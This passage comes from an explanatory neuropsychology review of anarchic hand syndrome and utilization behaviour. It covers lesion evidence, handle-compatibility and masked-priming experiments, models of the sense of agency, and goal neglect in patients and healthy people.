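The numbers are small, however, and the follow-up was uneven. Eighteen of the 42 patients still had symptoms when their doctors last reported on them, less than six months after the stroke, so nobody knows whether they later recovered. Doctors may also be more likely to keep seeing patients who fail to recover, and to publish their cases. One patient with damage to the corpus callosum, the cingulate cortex and a small part of the medial frontal lobe recovered completely, so this combination of damage doesn't guarantee lasting symptoms.

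Symptoms from damage to the corpus callosum alone aren't always short-lived either. Of the seven patients with such damage, three recovered within three months, but one still had symptoms at seven months and another at two years. One of these two was the woman who moved the wrong hand, and the other had conflict between the hands. In neither patient did objects clearly continue to trigger hand movements, so the 1991 proposal may still be roughly right for grasping and groping.

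Visible damage may also not show which connections a patient has lost. Pacella and colleagues mapped the lesions of BG, VR and a 78-year-old man, AA, and found almost no overlap in the grey matter. They compared each lesion with maps of nerve fibres in healthy people to estimate which connections it had cut. All three patients had probably lost connections in the rear part of the corpus callosum, in long tracts between the frontal lobe and regions further back, and in the tract that carries motor commands to the spinal cord.

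These shared losses could be necessary for anarchic hand. But a large stroke cuts many long tracts wherever it occurs, and the researchers did not control for lesion size. They also had no comparison group of patients who had lost the same connections but could control both hands. Their results don't show which lost connections make the disorder last.

They complicate the review's categories, though. Cardile and colleagues counted BG among the patients with an intact corpus callosum because her visible lesion had spared it, but the fibre maps suggest that she had lost some of its connections. Other patients who seemed to have damage at only one site may have had similar hidden losses.

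"Lasting symptoms" can also mean different things in different patients. AA, whose damage was mostly towards the back of the brain, grasped and groped at objects for at least four months after his stroke. By seven months he had stopped, but his left arm still floated upwards and his left hand clutched at his own body.

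## Measuring how strongly objects drive an anarchic hand

Seeing an anarchic hand grab an ice cream doesn't show how much the ice cream itself contributed. Measuring that requires comparing how the hand responds under different conditions, for example when an object faces the affected hand and when the same object faces the other way. It also requires a comparison with healthy people, because their hands respond to irrelevant objects too, though much more weakly.

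### How much a handle matters to healthy people

The basic measure comes from Tucker and Ellis's button-pressing experiment, in which the handle's side was irrelevant to the answer. A trial is congruent when the handle faces the hand that has to respond, and incongruent when it faces the other hand. The compatibility effect is the average response time on incongruent trials minus the average on congruent ones.

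The effect is reliable but small. In a similar task used by McBride and colleagues, people squeezed a device with one hand or the other, and the effect averaged 16 ms in young adults and 14 ms in 25 older ones. The older group took about 609 ms to respond, so the handle changed their response time by roughly 2%.

In *On the relations between seen objects and components of potential actions* (1998), Tucker and Ellis concluded that intentions work on possible actions the brain has already represented. If they are right, the brain can represent an action the person doesn't want before any goal has an influence.

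A handle may produce the compatibility effect simply because it sticks out to one side. People respond faster on the side where something catches the eye, whether or not they could grasp it. Researchers have argued for over twenty years about how much of the effect this accounts for.

Rounis, van Polanen and Davare (2018), in *A direct effect of perception on action when grasping a cup*, largely avoided the problem by measuring grip instead of speed. Twelve people picked up a cup by its rim to move it. The rim was the same size whether or not the cup had a handle. At their widest, their fingers opened to 102.8 mm when the cup had no handle, 101.2 mm when the handle pointed away from the grasping hand, and 100.0 mm when it pointed towards the hand.

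Gripping a handle requires a much narrower opening, about 55 mm in this experiment. People therefore seem to have partly prepared the handle grip while making a different one. Even a handle on the far side made the grip narrower, so a match between the handle's side and the hand's side can't easily explain this.

On other trials the same people had to take the cup by its handle as if to drink. The researchers included these trials to keep the handle relevant, and they may have had that effect. However, the grip people had used on the previous trial made no detectable difference.

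Healthy people can also ignore the handle when they need to. Bub and Masson (2010) point out that someone whose right hand is full or injured will reach with the left, even if the handle faces right.

### Reaching for a cup with the wrong hand

Patient ES had corticobasal degeneration and showed anarchic behaviour in both hands. In *Visual affordances direct action*, Riddoch, Edwards and colleagues had her respond to objects such as cups, using her left hand for objects on her left and her right hand for objects on her right. Only the object's position should have determined which hand she used, but she had trouble following this rule.

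According to Rounis and Humphreys, when the cup was on the left but its handle pointed right, ES tended to grasp it with her right hand, which was the wrong one. In healthy people, a badly placed handle typically only slows the response by one or two hundredths of a second.

She made fewer mistakes when the researchers asked her to point at the cup, and fewer when she responded to small lights instead of cups. If she had misunderstood the rule, she should have made the same mistakes when pointing. The mistakes she made in pointing depended on uncertainty about where the object would be and which hand she would need.

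ES also made fewer grasping errors when the cup was upside down, although the handle was in the same place. People seldom pick up an upside-down cup to drink from it, so what ES had learned about cups probably influenced her grasping, along with the handle's shape and position. This agrees with the finding of Riddoch, Humphreys and Edwards (2000), in *Neuropsychological evidence distinguishing object selection from action (effector) selection*, that ES often responded to an object in the familiar way when the rule called for something else.

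The pointing result is hard to reconcile with the idea that objects simply controlled ES's actions. If the handle had controlled her hands regardless of her task, it should have triggered right-hand movements whether she meant to point or to grasp. Her task evidently still influenced which features of the cup affected her movements. It determined what kind of movement she made, but had too little influence over which hand she used. The handle may even have had its effect because she intended to grasp something.

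Other patients' hands also respond selectively. VR, whose left hand went into the doctor's pocket, complained that she couldn't have anything in front of her because the hand took everything. Moro and colleagues asked her to keep her hands still on a table while they moved objects towards the left one. They wanted to know whether dangerous objects would affect it differently and whether it mattered how she saw her hand. They concluded that the type of object and visual feedback about the hand both influenced her symptoms.

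Objects could also help VR's left hand do what she wanted. When she mimed actions on request, that hand scored 55% for accuracy, compared with 73% when she used the real objects. Her right hand scored above 95% both times. The sensitivity to objects that makes the hand move when it should be still can therefore help when the person intends to use the object. VR's trouble with miming may have a separate cause, though, since damage to her corpus callosum could have cut the left hand off from knowledge of gestures in the left hemisphere.

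Even something that can't be grasped can distract an anarchic hand. In *Anarchic hand syndrome* (Kritikos, Breen and Mattingley, 2005), the man who could let go only on command made movements to a target on a drawing tablet. A second, irrelevant item on the tablet delayed the start of movements in general, but it disrupted his anarchic left hand most. His difficulty may therefore have been with anything noticeable that competed with the target, not only handles.

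### S.A.'s response times

McBride and colleagues measured the compatibility effect in S.A., a 72-year-old woman with corticobasal syndrome, the symptoms associated with corticobasal degeneration. Her right hand grasped any object that came near it. She insisted that she wasn't willing this, and she couldn't stop it by trying. Her left hand behaved normally, so it could serve as the comparison.

In each of 512 trials, S.A. saw a picture of a household object. She squeezed a device in her left hand if the object belonged in a kitchen, such as a frying pan, and one in her right hand if it belonged in a toolbox, such as a saw. The handle could face left or right.

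Her right hand responded 76 ms faster when the handle faced it than when the handle faced the left hand. This is about five times the usual effect. The effect across both hands was 39 ms, so her left hand must have shown almost none.

Her right hand was also slower, averaging 1,090 ms against 836 ms for the left. Slower responses often show larger differences between conditions, so the 76 ms effect may partly reflect this slowness. But the effect was still 7% of that hand's average response time, about three times the proportion in the older controls. McBride and colleagues also compared responses of similar speed from her two hands, mostly between 800 and 1,000 ms, and the handle still affected the right hand more.

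Slow movement and basal ganglia disease don't seem enough to produce such a large effect. Oguro, Ward and colleagues (2009), in *Automatic activation of motor programs by object affordances*, found that objects influenced people with Parkinson's disease, but no more strongly than usual.

The comparison with the controls is less secure. S.A.'s effect was 2.82 standard deviations above the older group's average, well beyond the conventional limit of 1.96. But McBride and colleagues had excluded as an outlier one older person whose effect was 111 ms in the opposite direction. The published figures imply that including this person would lower S.A.'s score to about 2.0, close to the limit. The difference between her hands is better evidence, because none of the healthy people showed the same combination of a slow hand and a much larger effect in that hand.

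S.A. always used her right hand for tools and her left for kitchen objects, because the researchers thought switching the assignment might confuse her. Her right hand could therefore have shown a larger effect because of the tools themselves. Healthy people showed similar effects for both kinds of object, which makes this unlikely, but S.A. may have differed from them. Reversing the assignment on another day would have settled the question, provided she could learn the new rule.

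The experiment also had no pictures of objects without handles, so it is unclear whether right-facing handles sped up the right hand or left-facing handles slowed it down to produce the 76 ms difference. If right-facing handles strongly activated the right hand, they should also have interfered when S.A. had to respond with her left. But the left hand's speed barely depended on which way the handle faced.

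Her mistakes give a little more support to the idea that handles activated the right hand. She used the wrong hand on only 10 trials. On eight of these, her right hand squeezed when she should have used the left, and the handle faced right on six of those eight.

So the experiment measured something much milder than what happened to S.A. outside the experiment. She looked at pictures while holding a device in each hand, and she almost always responded correctly. A large compatibility effect might reflect the same process that makes the anarchic hand take real objects, but in a weaker form that delays responses and seldom produces unwanted ones.

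### Suppressing a response to an unseen arrow

If seeing objects prepares actions in everyone, healthy people need some way to get rid of the actions they don't want. McBride and colleagues used a method called masked priming to look for an automatic way of doing this.

In masked priming, a double arrowhead, the prime, appears very briefly, pointing left or right. A jumble of lines, the mask, then replaces it, so people can't report which way it pointed. They respond to another arrowhead, the target, by squeezing with the hand on the side it points to.

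When the target follows quickly, people respond faster if the prime pointed the same way as the target, apparently because the unseen arrow has already led them to begin preparing that response. When the gap between the masked prime and the target is more than about 150 ms, the effect reverses, and people respond more slowly if the directions match. Researchers call this reversal the negative compatibility effect.

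The usual explanation is that the brain prepares the response, then suppresses it once the prime has gone or the mask has appeared, which makes the response slower to start. People presumably don't suppress it on purpose, because they don't know which way the prime pointed.

A mask can also produce the reversal if it contains pieces of both arrowheads, because the pieces that were not in the prime stand out as new and can prime the opposite response. McBride and colleagues therefore built their masks from random lines at angles different from those in the arrowheads.

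S.A. completed 672 trials with a prime lasting 50 ms, shorter than any she had seen in a preliminary identification test. The target appeared either 20 or 150 ms after the mask. The researchers sorted her responses by how long after the prime they occurred.

Her left hand behaved as expected. Its quick responses were faster when the prime pointed the same way as the target, but this effect had reversed by about 850 ms after the prime. The effect never reversed in her right hand, where a prime pointing the same way as the target still sped up responses 1,050 ms after it had appeared.

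To check whether this result could be due to chance, the researchers randomly relabelled the left hand's trials 100 times. None of the shuffled sets showed such a consistent advantage for matching primes. The researchers concluded that the right hand had lost the automatic suppression that the left hand still had.

Alternatively, suppression might have been intact but too weak to overcome an unusually strong response to the prime. In that case, the right hand's earliest responses should have shown a larger advantage than the left hand's, but they didn't. Suppression might also have been late. McBride and colleagues think this is unlikely because other older people show the reversal within 500 ms. But even S.A.'s good hand needed about 850 ms, so a long delay in the worse hand is still possible.

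Her errors don't show the lasting influence of the prime that her reaction times do. She made 66 errors, and in 62 of them, about 18% of the trials that required her left hand, she squeezed with the right hand instead. If the right hand had lost its suppression, it should have made more of these errors after primes pointing right, even with the longer gap. It did with the short gap (11 errors against 5), but with the longer gap it made 23 after each kind of prime. These numbers are too small to overturn the reaction-time result.

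The same trials give some evidence against the possibility that S.A.'s right hand was responding to whichever side stood out rather than to handles. Targets appeared to the left of, to the right of or above the centre of the screen. She responded faster when the target was on the same side as the correct hand, but by about the same amount for both hands. However, the right hand made more errors when the target was on the right, so position probably had some extra influence on that hand.

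### The medial frontal lobe and automatic suppression

S.A.'s brain scans can't show which region normally does the suppressing. She had lost tissue from the left medial frontal cortex, but the loss was slightly more prominent in the parietal cortex, and the caudate nucleus had shrunk on both sides. Her disease was also degenerative and spread gradually, so regions that looked normal on a scan may already have been working poorly.

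Small, stable lesions provide better evidence. In *Human medial frontal cortex mediates unconscious inhibition of voluntary action* (2007), Sumner and colleagues used masked priming in patients with small medial frontal lesions and concluded that this region is responsible for automatic suppression. Brain imaging in healthy people has also linked the supplementary motor area to such suppression, and the same area is active when people merely look at graspable objects.

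This offers a more specific version of Goldberg's account, in which the medial system restrains the lateral one. The priming experiments suggest that some of this restraint needs no intention. It applies to whatever response a stimulus has just triggered, including responses to arrows that people were not aware of seeing.

Sumner and Husain proposed in 2008 that this suppression indirectly helps people act on their goals. It quickly damps down an action that the surroundings have triggered, so that other actions can compete with it and a goal can determine which one is carried out. On this view, S.A. might have had a clear goal of normal strength, such as leaving an object alone, and still have grasped the object because the triggered grasp had not died away when it should have.

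This could explain why people with an anarchic hand so often know what they want. It can't fully explain S.A.'s case, because she also failed to stop the hand when she tried, and deliberate stopping probably depends partly on other processes. McBride and colleagues mention a 2010 scanning study in which part of the right frontal lobe associated with deliberate stopping was active only during a patient's unwanted movements. They suggest this activity might have been a failed attempt to stop the movements.

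### Preparing several actions at once

The neuroscientist Paul Cisek's affordance competition hypothesis describes how goals and objects could influence the same choice. Cisek proposed that the brain begins to prepare several available actions in parallel and chooses among them while still preparing them. Rounis and Humphreys contrast this with traditional theories, in which a person first builds a picture of the world, then decides what to do, and then plans the movement.

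In his mathematical model of reaching, each object a person attends to gives rise to a movement plan. The plans inhibit one another, and signals from elsewhere in the brain favour some over others. The plans compete across many connected regions. A choice based on how an object looks may appear first in the parietal cortex and spread forwards, while a choice based on a rule may begin in the frontal cortex and spread back. The person acts once enough of the network has settled on the same plan.

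This resembles the competition between schemas in Norman and Shallice's theory, but on a finer scale, since Cisek's competitors can be single movements towards different places. He also proposes that the same circuits plan movements and choose between them, so planning does not have to finish before choosing begins.

For ES, a cup on the left with its handle pointing right would produce at least two plans, one for the left hand, which the rule favoured, and one for the right, which the handle favoured. Turning the cup upside down would weaken the right hand's plan by making the grasp less familiar. When she only had to point, grasping would get little support, so the handle would matter much less.

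The results from healthy people also fit the idea that the brain prepares two grips at once. A handle they don't mean to touch makes their fingers open less widely, which shouldn't happen if the brain prepares only the movement it has chosen. The weaker grip could distort the stronger one before being overridden.

The hypothesis is less useful for explaining what has gone wrong in a particular patient. The wrong plan could win because the object activates it too strongly, because the goal gives the right plan too little support, or because the brain fails to suppress a plan it has already started. ES's mistakes are consistent with all three. S.A.'s priming results favour failed suppression, but her large compatibility effect could have come from the object activating the plan too strongly, and the two problems may be unrelated.

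McBride and colleagues suggest testing a large group of patients on both tasks. If objects have such a strong influence because suppression fails, the patients with the weakest reversal in masked priming should have the largest compatibility effects. It would be hard to recruit enough patients with corticobasal syndrome, since only about one person in five million develops it each year. The researchers had met three other patients with the syndrome besides S.A., but none could move well enough to do the tasks. Patients with small strokes in one supplementary motor area would be better, because they could show whether the two problems occur together without widespread disease.

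## Why some patients disown the action and others accept it

When Lhermitte asked his patients why they had used the objects in front of them, they gave answers like "I thought I had to do it" and "I thought you wanted me to use them". They were never surprised by their actions. People with an anarchic hand are usually annoyed and frustrated by it. One complained that the hand was "always trying to get into the act". Pacherie, who brings these remarks together, points out that both groups fail to hold back much the same kind of action. The kind of action therefore can't explain why they feel so differently about it.

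The two attitudes aren't exact opposites, because people with an anarchic hand say outright that they didn't mean to act, but patients with utilization behaviour seldom say that they wanted to. Pacherie contrasts them with people acting on a hypnotic suggestion, who readily invent personal reasons for what they do. Lhermitte's patients gave impersonal reasons, about what the situation or the examiner required. If they had misread the examiner, as the social hypothesis holds, these answers might be true. But C.U. said only that the apple was there, so accepting an action may amount to little more than not objecting to it.

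Healthy people mostly don't object to their actions either. *From action intentions to action effects* describes the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects, as something people rarely notice until an action goes wrong. Unlike a healthy person, though, C.U. apparently didn't notice anything wrong while peeling the examiner's apple.

### How the brain might check a movement

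Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert (2000), in *Abnormalities in the awareness and control of action*, tried to explain such differences with a model of how the brain controls movement. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, gave a shorter version. In this model, a person picks up a cup roughly as follows:

1. The person has a goal, which determines a desired state, such as holding the cup without letting it slip.
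2. A controller works out the motor commands that should produce this state. Visual information about the cup's shape and position fine-tunes the commands.
3. A predictor receives a copy of the commands and estimates what the hand is about to do and how that will feel.
4. The hand moves. The brain has no direct access to the hand's actual state, so it estimates this from the commands, the predictions and feedback from the senses.
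5. Comparators check the desired, predicted and actual states against one another.

The brain can compare the desired and predicted states before the hand moves, and so correct a command without waiting for feedback. It compares the predicted and actual states later, which helps it distinguish sensations the person caused from those that something else caused. In one experiment, people moved a robot arm with their left hand, which made a second robot arm stroke their right palm. None of them noticed the delay between the two movements, but the longer it was, up to 300 ms, the more the stroke tickled, presumably because the brain had not predicted the delay.

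Blakemore and colleagues conclude from experiments like this that people are aware of their goals and of what they expect a movement to do, but are mostly unaware of the motor commands, the small corrections and the hand's actual state, as long as they achieve their goal. In another study, people drew a line that looked straight on a screen, but false feedback made them move their unseen hand well off course without realising it.

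### Optic ataxia and other faults in the model

Blakemore and colleagues explain several disorders as faults in different parts of this process.

| Disorder | Proposed fault | What the patient notices |
|---|---|---|
| Optic ataxia | Visual details of the object don't fine-tune the commands | The reach is clumsy |
| Anarchic hand | The intended action no longer inhibits responses to objects | The hand isn't doing what they want |
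| Utilization behaviour | Nothing inhibits responses to objects, and the patient is unaware of goals and intended actions | Nothing wrong |
| Delusions of control | The patient is unaware of the predicted state | The action matches the intention but seems to be someone else's doing |

Optic ataxia is the converse of anarchic hand. People with optic ataxia see an object fairly clearly and intend to grasp it, but have difficulty doing so because its shape and position don't guide the hand properly. In anarchic hand, the hand may grasp an object skilfully when the patient doesn't want it to. The patient notices the conflict because she can still represent both the action she intends and what the hand is doing.

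Together, the two disorders suggest that goals and objects have partly separate influences on the controller. Blakemore and colleagues use "affordances" to mean the visual details that shape a grasp. The disorders show less about affordances in Gibson's sense, since a person with optic ataxia who fumbles for a cup evidently still perceives that she could pick it up.

Patients with schizophrenia who have delusions of control do what they intended to do but feel that an outside force made them do it. If Blakemore and colleagues are right about the cause, an action that matches a person's goal won't feel like their own unless they were also aware of the movement's expected result.

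### A missing goal or an unnoticed one

Blakemore and colleagues' account of utilization behaviour is less clear than the table suggests. In the main text, they write that these patients have no awareness of their goals and intended actions, and discover what they have done only after doing it. In a diagram caption, they make the stronger claim that the patient forms no intentions.

In explaining the model, Iaccarino and colleagues similarly begin with a lack of awareness of personal goals but conclude that the damage impairs the ability to represent those goals. The patient then has no desired state to use as a reference, and so cannot inhibit an action that the surroundings elicit.

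These claims differ because a goal can guide someone who isn't thinking about it. A driver deep in conversation may take every turn towards home without thinking of home. If she ended up at her office instead, she would realise that something had gone wrong, because getting home had been her goal all along, even though she wasn't aware of it.

If patients with utilization behaviour have goals but aren't aware of them, those goals should still affect what they do. A thirsty patient who picked up an empty glass should look for water, even if he couldn't explain why. He might also hesitate when an object drew him away from what he wanted, without complaining about it. Since an unnoticed goal could still inhibit competing actions, his failure to inhibit them would need a separate explanation, which is presumably why Blakemore and colleagues propose two faults.

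If the patients represent no goal, a single fault could explain both why they act and why they don't mind. In that case, they should give up when the glass turns out to be empty, show no hidden signs of conflict, and do very little when nothing around them prompts an action. The apathy of Lhermitte's patients fits the last prediction, but a person might also be inert because he can't start acting on the goals he has.

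Neither claim seems right in its strongest form. L.E. could carry out the examiners' tasks, and some of Humphreys's patients could repeat instructions they were failing to follow. L.E.'s behaviour between tasks suggested that the trouble may lie in forming or keeping a goal without help.

An examiner could test a patient's awareness of his actions by gently stopping his hand halfway to a pair of glasses and asking what he was about to do. If patients learn of their actions only afterwards, the patient shouldn't know. If he instead replies that he was going to put on the glasses but has no idea what for, then he is aware of what the movement was meant to achieve, and the problem lies with any further purpose.

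### The aim of a movement and the goal it serves

One of Lhermitte's patients in the supposed museum noticed a hammer and nails, hammered a nail into the wall and hung up a painting. He could hardly have done this without any desired states, since he had to aim the hammer at the nail and get the painting onto it. In the model, a controller works out commands to achieve a desired outcome, so the objects or the setting must have supplied one.

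The immediate aim of a movement, such as grasping a cup, is different from the person's wider goal, such as having a drink or being a polite guest. A guest who picks up the host's cup by mistake may grasp it perfectly but fail to be polite. Iaccarino and colleagues' claim that the patient has no desired state to use as a reference can only be true of the wider goal.

Pacherie objects to the comparator model by arguing that patients with either disorder skilfully make movements that suit the object. Their motor systems therefore seem to have correct information about the desired, predicted and actual states, and to correct errors by comparing them. Neither group attributes its movements to the CIA or a computer, as people with delusions of control may do, so their predictors seem to work too. If these comparisons alone produced the sense of agency, both groups should feel the same about what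 they do.

G.P.'s case is a good argument against explaining the contrast between patients by comparing an action's immediate aim with its result. When her hand grabbed her brother's ice cream, the immediate aim was presumably to get the ice cream, so the result matched the aim. She was still mortified. The action conflicted with her wider goal of getting through dinner without embarrassment.

Blakemore and colleagues could reply that their model includes a goal as well as a desired state. People with an anarchic hand would compare what the hand did with their goal, while patients with utilization behaviour would have no goal to compare it with. But the model has only one chain from goal to desired state to movement, and G.P.'s hand movements had an aim that didn't come from her goal. To explain her case, the model would need a second source of aims and a higher-level comparison between the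 action and her wider goal. That comparison would then explain her protest, and the comparisons that guide the grasp would explain only why the hand was so competent.

The distinction therefore settles part of the dispute by showing how a patient's motor system can have a desired state while the patient lacks a relevant goal. But it doesn't show whether patients with utilization behaviour fail to represent their wider goals, fail to notice them, or have goals too weak to affect their actions.

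It is also uncertain whether the low-level comparisons are as healthy as Pacherie supposes, because she infers this from skilled movement and from the problems patients don't report. Jenkinson, Edelstyn and colleagues tested the sense of agency directly in one patient (*Anarchic hand with abnormal agency following right inferior parietal lobe damage*). LX, a 26-year-old woman, had a left arm that pulled her hair, grabbed her at night as if to strangle her, and took food out of her supermarket trolley.

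LX and eight healthy people watched a screen that showed their hidden hand. In one condition, they lifted a finger repeatedly and saw it move. In others, they saw a recording that contradicted what they were doing, such as a still hand while they moved or a moving hand while they kept still. They then rated how much they agreed with statements about being in control, on a scale from −3 to +3.

Healthy people felt strongly in control when the picture was accurate and felt very little control when it was false. LX's ratings stayed between −0.5 and +1 throughout. She felt less control than they did over movements she had intended and could see, but more control than they did when the picture was false. Jenkinson and colleagues conclude that an anarchic hand is not always purely a problem of motor control.

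LX had also lost most of her sense of position in her left arm, so she had little to compare with what she saw. This could explain her lukewarm ratings even if she had no general problem with agency. The test was short, and her damage was in the parietal lobe, so the result may not apply to people with the frontal form. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the comparisons work whenever an anarchic hand moves skilfully.

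### Working out what one was doing

According to the narrative account, the sense of agency comes from people interpreting their own actions in light of what they think they believe and want, much as they would interpret someone else's actions. Pacherie mentions that when young children achieve something by luck, they say they meant to do it all along.

She considers several ways in which this account might explain the contrast. Some people may always have been more inclined to disown their actions, but they should then be about equally common in both disorders, since personality doesn't determine who has a stroke. Or people with an anarchic hand may have become bad at interpreting themselves, but then it would be odd for them to misinterpret only what one hand does.

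A more promising version is that patients with utilization behaviour no longer check their actions against their picture of themselves, and so accept them as their own by default. Their impersonal explanations give this some support. Pacherie notes that this version could be combined with the comparator model. The comparators would produce a basic sense of agency, which people would then confirm or override by checking the action against their picture of themselves. People with an anarchic hand could still override it, but patients with utilization behaviour could not.

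Pacherie still thinks that how patients interpret their actions doesn't fully explain why some disown them and others don't. A failure to interpret one's actions wouldn't make a person inert when there was nothing to react to. And healthy people who notice that they have absent-mindedly done the wrong thing don't usually disown it, although it conflicts with what they thought they were doing. Pacherie thinks the main difference between them and patients who disown their actions is that healthy people can stop.

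She also cites a patient whose anarchic right hand seemed to make movements just before he intended them. He complained about these movements, even though a narrative that made sense of them should have been easy to find. But the case is less damaging to the narrative account than it looks, because he had no intention for the movement to match when the hand moved. Almost any theory that compares actions with current intentions would predict that such a movement felt wrong.

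### The feeling of willing an action

Pacherie therefore adds a third set of mechanisms, which form intentions from within and carry them out. She suggests that these actions come with a distinctive feeling of urge or effort. She holds that patients with utilization behaviour have lost these mechanisms. If so, they can't feel that an action is unwilled, whereas people with an anarchic hand feel that their will is powerless.

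Frith and colleagues had already proposed part of this, according to Pacherie. In their model, the supplementary motor area selects movements and inhibits responses to outside triggers, while a separate, higher system deals with goals. Damage to one supplementary motor area would leave the higher system intact, so the person would notice what the hand was doing wrong. Damage to the higher system would cause utilization behaviour.

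C.U.'s normal scores on frontal tests are hard to reconcile with this proposal. Either the tests missed damage to the higher system or, as Della Sala holds, losing both supplementary motor areas is enough to stop a person from objecting to the action.

Frith and colleagues also held that the processes damaged in anarchic hand are unconscious, and that awareness of action remains intact. Pacherie disagrees, because patients could feel an urge to move without moving when surgeons electrically stimulated the supplementary motor area. In another experiment, people pressed a key when they heard a sound, then reported the time of the press using a rotating clock hand. A magnetic pulse over the primary motor cortex delayed the press a lot and the reported time much less. A pulse over the supplementary motor area delayed the press much less but had a greater effect on the reported time.

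These results suggest that the supplementary motor area contributes to people's awareness of moving. They don't show that it produces a feeling specific to willed actions, since the people in the second experiment were responding to a sound. They also don't show that people disown an action because the urge is absent. Most people lock their front door without any sense of effort and still regard the action as their own. Pacherie's proposal explains the protests best if the missing urge matters only when the person also wants something else.

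### Weighing the evidence of authorship

*Sense of agency in health and disease* takes a different approach, treating agency as something the brain has to estimate from several imperfect cues. Some are internal, such as the intention to move, and others are external, such as the sight of the hand taking the cup. In the simplest version, each cue counts in proportion to its reliability:

estimate = sum of (weight × cue)

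weight of a cue = (1 / its variance) ÷ (sum of 1 / variance for all cues)

Suppose a person's sense of having performed an action is an estimate between 0 ("I didn't do this") and 1 ("I did this"). In this invented example, the sight and feel of the moving hand give an estimate of 0.9, with a variance of 4, and a comparison with the person's goal gives 0.1. If the comparison is reliable, with a variance of 1, its weight is 0.8 and the combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so the person disowns the action. If the comparison is very unreliable, with a variance of 16, its weight falls to 0.2 and the combined estimate rises to 0.74, so the person accepts the action.

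The full version also includes what the person expected beforehand, and has some indirect support. Hints about what an action will cause affect people's sense of agency more when the movement is involuntary and internal cues are therefore weaker. In another study, surgeons stimulated the brains of seven patients. Strong stimulation of the parietal cortex made them believe they had moved when they hadn't. Strong stimulation of part of the premotor cortex made them move without realising it.

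Applied to the two disorders, the approach explains why patients might sincerely accept as their own an action they didn't intend. But it assumes that patients with utilization behaviour can't access their goals, which is roughly what needs explaining. The review also leaves open whether these patients fail to represent intended movements or only fail to access the representations, though either failure would make the internal cue useless.

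More recent evidence suggests that goals matter more to the sense of agency than predictions do. Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, ran two experiments, each with 16 healthy people. Participants moved a pen quickly to hit a target on a screen, but couldn't see their hand or the cursor. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, though the colour was sometimes false. On some trials, participants rated how responsible they felt for the colour, from 0 to 100.

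People rated their responsibility high after seeing green and low after seeing red, and whether they had actually moved accurately made little difference. If agency depends on prediction, people who missed should have felt more responsible after red than after green, because their motor commands should have led the brain to predict a miss. For misses of 40 to 120 pixels, predictions did seem to have some influence, but their estimated effect was only about a quarter to a third as large as the goal's.

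Schreiner and colleagues acknowledge that people's wish to take credit for success and avoid blame for failure would also produce this pattern. They didn't check whether participants had noticed their misses. Still, the results make it easier to understand why a person might disown a hand that moves accurately, since the movement can feel wrong if it brings about something the person didn't want.

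These accounts are harder to apply to utilization behaviour. If the sense of agency comes from achieving a goal, patients without a goal should have little sense of agency, and their flat, impersonal explanations fit this quite well. But Blakemore and colleagues hold that these patients mistakenly experience their actions as intended. They might be right if achieving the movement's immediate aim were enough to produce a sense of agency, but then people with an anarchic hand should also experience its actions as intended, and they don't.

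The experiment can't show which kind of goal matters, because hitting the target was both the aim of the movement and what the participants wanted. Researchers could separate the two by paying participants whenever the target turned red, while still asking them to aim for the target. If participants then felt more responsible when it turned red, their wider goal would be shaping their sense of agency even when the movement missed its aim.

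## Patients who can state an instruction but do not follow it

Some of these patients can state the instruction they are failing to follow, which they shouldn't be able to do if they simply had no goal. The Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked patients with frontal damage to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say, "I must raise my hand!" but not try to raise it. The psychologist Alan Baddeley described a patient who had scissors and string in front of him and had been told not to cut yet. He began cutting at once. When someone pointed out the mistake, he carried on, saying, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it."

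Duncan and Baddeley discuss both observations in *The central executive component of working memory*. The patient with the scissors seems to show utilization behaviour, since the objects presumably prompted the cutting and the instruction did not prevent it. But nothing obvious was prompting Luria's patients to do something else, and they still did not start the instructed action. An exaggerated response to objects therefore can't be the whole problem.

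It is also unclear whether these patients had the goal they described. "I must raise my hand" might have been an accurate record of what the examiner wanted that didn't direct the patient to do anything, like Anscombe's list of groceries when it serves as an inventory.

### Letters, digits and a sign to switch sides

Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, called this failure "goal neglect", meaning that a person disregards a requirement they have understood and remembered. They argued that some healthy people do this too, and that it feels to them as though the requirement has slipped their mind.

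Doctors had noticed such failures only now and then, so researchers needed a task that would produce them reliably. Duncan and Baddeley describe one in which 13 pairs of letters or digits appeared side by side on a screen, one pair every 400 ms. Participants had to follow three rules:

- Repeat the letters aloud and ignore the digits.
- Report letters only from the side named at the start of the trial.
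- When a plus sign appears after the tenth pair, watch the right side for the rest of the trial. When a minus sign appears, watch the left.

Two pairs of letters came after the sign. If a trial began on the left and then showed a plus, someone following the instructions would report the last two letters from the right. Someone who neglected the sign would keep reading from the left.

Half the trials required no switch, so a person could get those right while ignoring the sign. The researchers therefore scored trials in sets of four. To pass a set, a participant had to get right at least one trial with a switch and one without. A trial counted as right if the participant reported more letters from the correct side than from the wrong one, both before and after the sign.

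The researchers also made it hard to forget what the signs meant. Participants had to explain them before the scored trials began, and those who got it wrong heard the rule again and practised more. A piece of paper reading MINUS lay on the table to their left throughout, and one reading PLUS to their right.

Of 90 healthy adults, 73 passed at least two of the first three sets. Fifteen passed none. All 15 ignored the sign, and 14 of them stayed on the side where they had started, yet all 15 could state the rule correctly afterwards.

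At least some of them could follow the rule. After the first three sets, the researchers asked everyone to repeat it. They also began asking half the participants after each trial which sign they had seen and which side they had watched. Seven of the 15 soon started switching and did the rest of the task correctly. People who had passed one set rarely failed a later one.

The same task was much harder for seven patients with head injuries, whose scans showed damage mostly in the frontal lobes. Five of them (71%) passed none of the first three sets, compared with 17% of the healthy adults. But the study can't show that goal neglect is specific to frontal damage, because it included no patients with damage elsewhere and because head injuries often harm connecting fibres in ways that scans miss.

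Duncan and Baddeley report only the patients' results from before any prompting, so it is unclear whether prompts helped the patients as much as they helped healthy people. A prompt clearly isn't enough for some patients, since the man with the scissors kept cutting after someone had corrected him.

### The relation to general intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists often attribute this to general intelligence, or *g*, and the best measures of it require people to solve unfamiliar problems. Duncan and Baddeley used the Culture Fair test, which consists of puzzles such as choosing the shape that completes a pattern.

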